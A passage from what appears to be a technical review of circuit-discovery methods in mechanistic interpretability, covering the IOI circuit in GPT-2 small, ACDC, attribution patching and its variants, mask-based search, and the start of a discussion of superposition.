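The IOI study is still the most thorough example of this kind of search. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for the heads that feed into those they had already found. In every path-patching experiment, they corrupted the sentence by replacing its names with three random ones, and they averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

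Wang and colleagues began by testing the direct route from each head to the logits at the last word of the prompt. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out as helpful. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.) On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head writes, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name mover heads.

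In the same experiment, corrupting two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, *increased* the logit difference. These heads also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they let the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". The name movers seem to copy whatever they attend to, so their values needed no further explanation. Their keys come from early in the sentence, before anything has marked one name as the answer, so the researchers concentrated on the queries. Path patching into the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers corrupted the paths from all four to the queries at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". These heads therefore normally suppress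 attention to the subject of the sentence, and the paper calls them S-inhibition heads.

An S-inhibition head could suppress attention to "John" by passing on the name itself or by passing on where the first "John" stands. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and patched the outputs of the four heads into the original run. Swapping the first two names, for instance, reverses the information about position but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Replacing the names with random ones, in the same pattern, keeps the position but makes the name useless. The logit differences were:

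| Information about the name | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the correct, random or reversed name. The average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. Both signals affect the output, but position has more than twice the effect of the name. With both reversed, the logit difference favors "John" almost as strongly as it originally favored "Mary".

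The position seems to be relative, meaning the distance between the first "John" and the second. Adding words to the start of the sentence shifts both names without changing that distance. When Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from such sentences, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56).

The S-inhibition heads put about half their attention on the second "John" and don't attend directly to the first, so information about the first must already have been moved to the second. Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads found four heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Patching into the keys of these induction heads then found two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Testing the keys of the S-inhibition heads found three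 more heads with less distinct attention patterns.

To check this part of the account, Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the position was wrong. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions did less than 8% as much damage.

The whole circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads:

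| Role | Heads | What they do in the Mary-and-John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record "John" at the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this information to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
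| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter mainly when the name movers are missing |

In effect, the model detects which name has occurred twice, excludes it, and copies the other. The circuit that does this reproduces most of the model's performance when everything else is mean-ablated, though how to score that is a separate question. If the model finds the answer by excluding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" caused no such increase (0.4%),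 so the errors did not come from simply adding a sentence.

They don't make much of this, because someone could have thought of the same trick without knowing anything about the circuit. A larger gap is that the study doesn't establish what the MLP blocks do, though they clearly do something the task needs. The circuit contains only attention heads, and every test of it leaves the MLP blocks working normally. Yet ablating the first MLP block alone makes the model score the wrong name above the right one. Ablating any one of the others has little effect, but ablating all of them together lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

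### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly. Several roles in the circuit belong to more than one head, so they ablated all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any. This was the experiment in which the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues repeated the path-patching experiment on the damaged model to see where the answer now came from. Heads that had previously contributed little were now the main contributors. Both negative name movers became less harmful, and one of them, head 10.7, now helped. From the heads that had gained influence, they picked the eight that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another group. They acknowledge that the 2% cutoff was arbitrary.

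Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers even in the intact model. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One attends more to the first "John", and another attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that dropout may explain why the model has backups. Dropout randomly switches off some activations during training, which favors models that don't depend too heavily on any one part.

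This difficulty applies to ablation in general, because an ablation measures a part's effect after the rest of the model has adjusted to its removal. The model was clearly using the name movers, but ablating them did not show this because other heads compensated.

Restoring activations to a corrupted run reveals both inputs of $\max(a, b)$ because both are fully active on the clean prompt. It may not reveal a backup name mover, because the restored activation comes from a clean run, where the name movers are intact and the backup contributes comparatively little. If a backup were completely inactive while the name movers worked, neither ablating it in a clean run nor restoring it to a corrupted one would reveal it, and one would have to ablate the name movers first to find it.

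### ACDC

The IOI search took a great deal of human judgement about where to look next. Conmy and colleagues automated the repetitive part with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC. It begins with the model's whole graph and tries to delete one edge at a time:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Let the candidate circuit $H$ be the whole graph $G$, and put its nodes in order from the output back to the input.
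3. At the current node, take the incoming edges one by one, starting with those from the latest layers.
4. Give the chosen edge its corrupted activation, along with all the edges already deleted, and run the model on the clean prompts. Call the circuit without this edge $H_{\text{new}}$.
5. Delete the edge permanently if
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$
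   and keep it otherwise.
6. Once every incoming edge has had its turn, go to the next node.

The KL divergence measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the whole model's, and the researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. If deleting an edge takes it to 0.12, the increase is 0.02, so the edge is removed and the next increase is measured from 0.12. If deleting the next edge takes it to 0.20, the increase is 0.08 and that edge stays. Because $\tau$ limits the increase from each deletion, not the total increase, a hundred deletions that each add 0.02 would raise the divergence by 2.

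Each test requires a forward pass over all the prompts, so a search on GPT-2 small could need up to 32,491 passes. In practice it needs fewer, because the algorithm can skip any node that has lost all its outgoing edges and so can't affect the output. For one IOI run, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences and gave each head a single input, which made the graph smaller. The run took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

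On the IOI task, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified by hand. These nine include name movers and S-inhibition heads, and they are enough to do the task by themselves. (The paper is inconsistent about whether they also include previous-token heads.) On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them belong to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found, and they cover all five of its component types.

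These good results show that ACDC can avoid false positives at a strict threshold, but it recovered only part of each circuit. It found nine of the 26 heads in one, and about a quarter of the 262 edges in the version of the hand-made Greater-Than circuit that Conmy and colleagues used for comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, therefore overstates the results when it credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for both tasks.

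Lowering the threshold $\tau$ from 0.0575 to about 0.004 expanded the IOI circuit to 443 edges. This recovered more of the known circuit, including the negative name movers, but also added many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported. Some of these may be false positives and others may be parts that the original study missed, but there is no independent answer to check against.

When ACDC uses logit difference as its score, it always removes the negative name movers, because deleting them improves the score. Conmy and colleagues did not recover these heads with logit difference at any threshold. KL divergence works better because it penalises any departure from the full model's predictions, including one that raises the logit difference.

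More generally, the results vary a lot with the settings. Conmy and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and measured how well ACDC separated the edges of each hand-made circuit from the rest. On their scale (the area under the ROC curve), 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Task | KL divergence, resampling | Task's own score, resampling | KL divergence, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
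| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

The docstring task uses a small model that completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of the right argument. Conmy and colleagues also tested two tiny transformers compiled directly from known programs, the only cases in which the right circuit is known for certain. Zero ablation recovered both circuits perfectly, while resampling scored 0.679 on one and 0.200 on the other. These results count against choosing KL divergence with resampling by default, even though it looks best in the table.

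The docstring result also shows that agreement with a hand-made circuit may mean little. With the threshold $\tau = 0.095$, ACDC returned 34 edges that closely match the 37 in the reference circuit. The whole model has an average logit difference of 0.48 in favour of the right argument. ACDC's circuit scores −1.7 and the reference circuit −1.6, so on average both give a wrong argument a higher logit. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold, ACDC kept 258 edges. This larger circuit scored 0.58, much closer to the whole model's score, but its edges matched the reference circuit much less well.

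Perhaps ACDC is better used to suggest where to look. Mathwin and colleagues applied it to a behaviour that nobody had mapped, in which GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The resulting graph had a node with many connections where they might not have thought to look, in the MLP block of layer 7 at the word "is". The model appeared to gather information about the name at "is" and read it from there when predicting the pronoun. They then examined attention patterns in runs without ablation and found heads attending to "Dave" and later heads attending to "is", consistent with the graph.

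### Searching in both directions

Because ACDC corrupts clean runs, it can miss redundant components. If the output is $\max(a, b)$ and ACDC tests $a$ first, corrupting $a$ doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes it. Corrupting $b$ then does change the output, because $a$ is already corrupted, so ACDC keeps $b$. If it tested $b$ first, it would keep $a$ instead. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer, where ACDC kept only one of the two inputs. The order of testing also affected their results on a real model, a two-layer transformer completing repeated sequences.

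Chen and colleagues propose running the search in both directions. For each edge, their version of ACDC adds the damage from corrupting it in a clean run to the change from restoring it in a corrupted run, and compares the sum with the threshold. Running the two searches separately and comparing the circuits also classifies edges by gate type. An edge found only by corrupting clean runs counts as part of an AND gate, one found only by restoring corrupted runs as part of an OR gate, and one found both ways as part of an ADDER.

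They tried this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, then checked the labels by deleting one or two edges into the same node, 30 times per node. The results fit the theory. Deleting one AND edge did about as much harm as deleting two, while deleting one OR edge did little harm. Deleting two ADDER edges was clearly worse than deleting one.

The labels also make some sense in terms of the known circuit. Edges into an AND gate mostly come from heads with different roles. For example, a name mover needs input from both an S-inhibition head and an induction head. Edges into an OR gate nearly always come from heads with the same role, as expected if OR gates represent interchangeable copies. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head.

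Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task. Removing a circuit did more damage to the model if the search had used both directions, which suggests that this search had found more of the redundant parts. Searching in both directions also produced circuits that varied less across 30 random seeds. For ACDC on IOI, it reduced the average number of edges on which two circuits disagreed by 3.4 in circuits of 100 edges and by 127 in circuits of 5,000, which is only about 3% of the circuit's size in both cases.

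When Chen and colleagues instead kept the circuit and ablated everything outside it, ACDC's two-way circuits did about as well as its ordinary ones, and circuits found by restoration alone did worse. The theory also predicts this, since an OR gate needs only one of its inputs to keep working, while an AND gate needs all of them. They accept that this result makes the practical advantage hard to demonstrate and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

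The gate labels can also be wrong, because real edges carry vectors rather than ones and zeros, and whether an edge "appears" in a search depends on the threshold. If the search that corrupts clean runs keeps more edges than the search that restores corrupted ones, some ADDER edges will show up only in the larger circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues deal with this by making the two circuits the same size. Misclassification was acceptable at that setting by their own measure, but there is no particular reason for a model to contain as many AND edges as OR edges. A two-way version of ACDC also needs two forward passes for each edge it tests, which doubles the computation in a search that was already slow on a model with 124 million parameters.

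## Locating a circuit by attribution and learned masks

Exact patching needs at least one run of the model for every component or edge it tests, which soon becomes impractical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations that could be patched when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, processes a 1,024-token prompt. Two families of methods avoid testing them one by one. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Mask methods attach an adjustable switch to each component or edge and train all the switches together.

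### Estimating a patch from the gradient

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which relies on the fact that a smooth function looks nearly straight over a short distance. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ the score, such as the logit difference. The first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation is

$$L(a') \approx L(a) + (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

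The gradient $\partial L/\partial a$ is the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. The estimated effect of the patch is therefore the dot product of the change in activation and the gradient. Suppose a component outputs (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The change is (−2, 1), so the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −1.2, which means patching this component should lower the score by about 1.2.

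The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store every activation.
3. Work backwards from the clean score to the input, computing the gradient for every activation.

Training uses the same backward calculation, which computes the gradients at each layer from those at later layers, so a single pass covers the whole network. Each estimate then takes only a multiplication.

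Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). There are far more edges than components, but they need no extra passes. The input to a component is a plain sum of what its incoming edges carry. Adding 1 to what any one of these edges carries adds 1 to the sum, so all of them have the same gradient. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient at the receiver's input, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

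$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

In GPT-2 small, the forward passes give the change at each of the 157 sending nodes, and the backward pass gives the gradient at each of the 445 receiving inputs. Multiplying each change by the gradient at every later input produces the scores for all 32,491 edges.

Syed and colleagues averaged the size of each edge's score over many prompt pairs and kept the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. They compared the results with the hand-made circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task. EAP matched these circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. On IOI, the signs of the scores were usually as expected, negative for corrupting an edge from a name mover and positive for corrupting an edge from a negative name mover.

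But the estimates themselves were poor. The docstring model is small enough that Syed and colleagues could measure the effect of patching every edge. The estimated effects correlated only weakly with the measured ones ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large. Some of the worst errors were on edges from the embeddings. As an activation moved from its clean to its corrupted value, the score changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change.

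Surprisingly, such rough estimates could compete with ACDC, which runs every intervention. This may be partly because matching a hand-made circuit is a lenient test. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than scored 0.51.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

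A gradient can also miss an effect completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Let $x$ be 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true difference in output is 1, but the estimate depends on where we measure the gradient:

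| Where we measure the gradient | Gradient | Estimated difference (gradient × 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean point, $x = 2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted point, $x = 0$ | 1 | 2 |
| Average over the path from 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The function is flat at the clean point, so attribution patching finds no effect. At the corrupted point, the function is still rising, and the estimate is twice the true value. Integrated gradients gives the right answer by averaging the gradient over the whole path, because adding up a function's slope over an interval gives its total change.

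Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. They run the model on blends of the two prompts and average the gradients. Words can't be blended, but their embeddings can. If $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

With $m = 1$, this is ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, which takes about five times as long. In the example above, five steps measure the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

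Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the score. Ordinary EAP can't use it because the divergence between the clean run and itself is zero, which is the minimum, so every gradient there is zero too. The blended runs differ from the clean one and have useful gradients.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of each edge on six tasks in GPT-2 small. To choose a circuit from the scores, they started at the output and repeatedly added the edge with the largest score, ignoring signs, among those leading into a node already in the circuit. Simply taking the highest scores can leave edges that lead nowhere. They measured the faithfulness of circuits at a range of sizes, mostly from 30 to 1,000 edges:

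| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | EAP and EAP-IG both level off near 0.6, while exact patching passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | Both pass 0.8, but exact patching does better in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or later) | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
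| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | EAP's circuits fail completely until they reach 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | EAP-IG leads by a wide and growing margin |

On subject-verb agreement, EAP scored a necessary edge, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP block, too low. Many of the heads it selected also had no incoming edges, so they received no information from the clean prompt. After Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty.

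EAP-IG is clearly better than EAP on these tasks, though not because it estimates the effects of individual patches much more accurately. Its scores correlate better with the exact scores, above 0.8 on every task, but its average error is not consistently smaller. Its edge ranking agrees better with the exact ranking only for roughly the top 50 edges.

The OR gate may help explain this. Chen and colleagues built one from the same function, with $x$ as the sum of two heads' outputs. Suppose each head outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting either head alone has no effect, and ordinary EAP correctly gives both a score of 0. EAP-IG blends the whole prompt, so both heads change together and each gets a score of magnitude 0.5. This score is a wrong estimate of the effect of patching one head, but it is more useful for choosing a circuit, which needs at least one of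 the two heads.

The details of the path seem to matter little. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging only two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat this simpler method only on subject-verb agreement. A later variant, EAP-GP, chooses its path according to how the model responds at each step. Seth and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG, and they recommend EAP-IG as the default.

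### Correcting the attribution estimates

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large measured effects and small attribution scores. They found two common causes.

The first is attention. Suppose a head compares two positions and the first one's score is higher by 6. The softmax gives it an attention weight of 0.9975, where the curve is almost flat. If the corrupted key makes the two scores equal, the weight drops by 0.4975 to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.015. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly with each corrupted query or key and use gradients only for the rest of the model. For all the queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

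The second cause is cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, its total effect is 1. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, at −9.9, the estimated total falls to 0.1. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. An effect that one layer had cancelled shows up when they block that layer.

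Their method, AtP\*, uses both remedies. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and it missed fewer important components than plain attribution patching. In one example on the largest model, the attention remedy accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. The second remedy helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tended to depend on the prompt. They recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts. For a larger set, they recommend using only the attention remedy for attention components and plain attribution patching for MLP neurons.

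Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient itself. Their method, relevance patching, still multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient, but obtains it from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique divides a network's output among its components, layer by layer, and tries to preserve the total at each step. In a transformer, the main changes are to treat some varying quantities as constants during the backward pass:

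- When the model rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size, the divisor stays fixed.
- When a head averages values using its attention weights, the weights stay fixed.
- When a neuron multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input, as in the common GELU function, the factor stays fixed.

Relevance patching requires two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. The test compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in each of eight models. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had almost no correlation with exact patching (0.006), while relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. Relevance patching also did better in the other models, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

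Fixing the attention weights prevents relevance from passing through a head's queries or keys, so the method should miss effects that work by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work this way, so I doubt that a high correlation for MLP outputs is enough to recommend the method for finding a whole circuit.

### Using exact measurements to correct the rest

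*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposed keeping the original estimates and measuring their errors. Patching a component exactly shows the error in its estimate. If other components have similar errors, that measurement can improve their estimates too.

On a single prompt, most errors have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch a small sample of components, including some with high estimates and some with low ones, and add the sample's median error to every estimate they haven't checked. For example, if the sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, they would add 0.03. The mean, 0.204, would be far too large for most of the estimates. They then use the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

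They tried this on individual MLP neurons, with 256 exact measurements per layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same time only on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. They also worked out how long the simpler approach would need to reach a total error of 1% of the total effect in Gemma-2-9B:

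| Task | Error with correction | Time with correction | Time to reach 1% by exact checks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.94% | 2.08 seconds per layer | 16.37 seconds per layer |
| Recalling facts | 1.20% | 1.30 seconds per layer | 21.84 seconds per layer |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.71% | 1.25 seconds per layer | 0.43 seconds per layer |

The correction saved a lot of time on IOI but did not reach the target on factual recall. On subject-verb agreement, it wasted time if 1% was acceptable, because 32 exact checks would have been enough.

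Errors can also recur for the same component across prompts, so Zhang and colleagues tried learning corrections from one set of prompts and applying them to the average effects on another. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall in two Qwen models, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But it increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B and did not clearly help on subject-verb agreement. Where the correction helped, they estimate that an analysis would need 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning the correction required.

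These are all errors in the estimated effects of single components. Zhang and colleagues warn that reducing them doesn't ensure that the chosen components form a faithful circuit when everything else is ablated.

### Training a mask

Mask methods search for a set of components or edges that works together. Each edge gets a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its normal activation, at 0 it carries a replacement, and in between it carries a mixture. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only these numbers. A simple objective is

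$$\min_m \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_m) + \beta \sum_e m_e$$

where $G$ is the whole model and $H_m$ is the model with the mask applied. The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions. The second is a sparsity penalty, which charges $\beta$ for each fully open edge. If $\beta$ is 0.01, closing an edge is worthwhile when it raises the divergence by 0.004 but not when it raises it by 0.03. A larger $\beta$ gives a smaller circuit.

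Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses gradient descent to learn a mask over edges. An earlier method, Subnetwork Probing, penalises each mask according to its probability of being non-zero. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use random noise as the replacement, so they don't need corrupted prompts for the search. For a component with activation $h_i$, their noisy version is

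$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the learned mask and $\epsilon_i$ is noise with the same mean and variance as the component's activations over a batch of prompts. If the activation is 10, the mask is 0.9 and the noise happens to be 4, the model receives 9.4. The training objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(y^{(i)} \,\|\, y_c^{(i)}\right) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[q(C \mid G) \,\|\, p(C)\right]$$

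where $y^{(i)}$ and $y_c^{(i)}$ are the predictions of the whole model and the noisy one on prompt $i$. The second term limits how much information the circuit $C$ keeps from the model. It does this by comparing the distribution of the noisy activations, $q$, with pure noise, $p$. This trade-off between prediction and compression is called an information bottleneck. After training, Bian and colleagues keep the components or edges with the highest values of $\lambda$, up to a chosen number.

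With noise, the batch serves as the comparison, so the choice of batch still matters. As with mean ablation, a batch of only IOI prompts can preserve the information that a name is repeated.

In GPT-2 small, IBCircuit recovered the nodes of the hand-made IOI circuit better than ACDC, attribution patching or Subnetwork Probing, but ACDC did better on Greater-Than. When Bian and colleagues searched for edges instead, IBCircuit beat ACDC and EAP on both tasks. It also scaled to GPT-2 XL, which has 2,235,025 edges in Bian and colleagues' graph. On IOI, IBCircuit gave a higher logit difference than EAP with circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges.

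Bian and colleagues treat a higher logit difference as better, which is questionable because a circuit can score higher by leaving out the negative name movers. Their KL divergence results are more convincing, and for edges they also favour IBCircuit on both tasks. However, IBCircuit is much slower than EAP-IG. In Seth and colleagues' toolkit, it trains for 1,000 passes through the data by default.

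### A subgraph that works for the wrong reason

Unlike estimates for single patches, mask methods account for how components interact. But they can also exploit these interactions to find a subgraph that gives the right output without being the mechanism the model uses.

Suppose four components contribute 5, −3, 2 and −2 to a logit difference, and nothing when corrupted, so the whole model scores 2. Keeping only the third component also gives 2, so optimizing for a small circuit with the right score would select that component alone and discard the two largest contributors. Exact patching would reveal all four effects. Using KL divergence over many prompts makes such coincidences less likely, because the circuit has to match the model's whole output on each prompt. But a model with tens of thousands of switches has a huge number of possible circuits, so some may still match by coincidence.

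Like ACDC, mask methods can miss redundant parts. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, keeping both incurs the sparsity penalty twice without improving the prediction.

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) considers this risk for a different kind of search. Khadka uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, to teach one neural network a general procedure for removing edges, instead of training a new mask for each behaviour. The search starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step, the network can remove a batch of edges, remove all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop. Removing edges earns a reward, but letting faithfulness fall below a target brings a heavy penalty.

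Khadka trained the network on twelve variants of IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task, and then tested it on seven other behaviours in GPT-2 small. After some extra training on each new behaviour, it found circuits with faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.995. To check that these weren't artefacts of the reward, Khadka ran three tests on the circuits found without the extra training:

- They contained most or all of the components that earlier studies had named, such as 7 out of 7 for gendered pronouns and 11 out of 12 for subject-verb agreement.
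- Ablating the circuit destroyed the behaviour.
- Random circuits of the same size were not faithful.

This is reasonable evidence that the circuits contain important parts of the mechanism, but weaker evidence that they contain little else. The circuit for gendered pronouns had 628 edges, and a circuit that large can easily include seven particular components out of 158. Removing it would destroy the behaviour even if only a few of its edges mattered.

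### When to use exact patching

Khadka also compared the trained network with ACDC and EAP-IG, looking for the smallest circuit from each that reached a faithfulness of 0.9. Faithfulness here means how closely the circuit matches the model's output distribution. A selection of the results shows how much the answer depends on the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Edges, ACDC | Forward passes, ACDC | Edges, EAP-IG | Edges, trained network |
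|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 |
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 9,782 | 2,000 | 700 |

(The EAP-IG column uses logit or probability difference to score the edges. An "opposite syllogism" asks the model to infer that B is false if A is true and the two are opposites.)

For the first two behaviours, EAP-IG finds circuits almost as small as ACDC's with a tiny fraction of the computation. For the other two, it needs roughly five to thirteen times as many edges as ACDC. Each search with the trained network takes about 2,500 forward passes, but training the network took about 600,000, and each new behaviour needs roughly 40,000 more. Khadka doesn't claim that it saves computation overall. ACDC also has failures, such as its best circuit for naming a country's capital, which reached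 only 0.72.

The size of the units matters as well as their number. Changing one neuron or head usually changes the rest of the model only slightly, so a gradient has a fair chance of predicting the result. Patching a whole layer is a larger change, and Kramár and colleagues suggest running the patch and measuring its effect instead of estimating it. Models also have few enough layers to make this practical. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP blocks, so there is little reason to estimate their effects either.

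When a model has millions of neurons or edges, a sensible compromise is to use attribution to make a shortlist and then patch each item on it exactly. This removes false positives but doesn't recover important components left off the list. To look for those, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the average effect of groups that include a given component with that of groups that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component left off the list. The test assumes that effects roughly add up, and it covers only the effect of patching each component by itself, so it can't rule out a backup head that matters only when other heads are missing.

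## Circuits built from features, neurons or weights

The searches described so far mostly used attention heads and MLP blocks as their units. The model's designers chose these parts, and nothing in training makes each one do a single job. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and processes every token of every text, so we learn very little from an edge into it. Wang and colleagues could show that the first MLP block was essential for choosing "Mary", but not what it computed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that large components in general play many unrelated roles in different texts.

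The neuron is the obvious smaller unit. Many neurons in the image model studied in *Zoom In* had a clear meaning, but some, like the one for both cats and cars, were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons in language models rarely seemed to correspond to clean features.

### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the layer's activations with that feature's direction:

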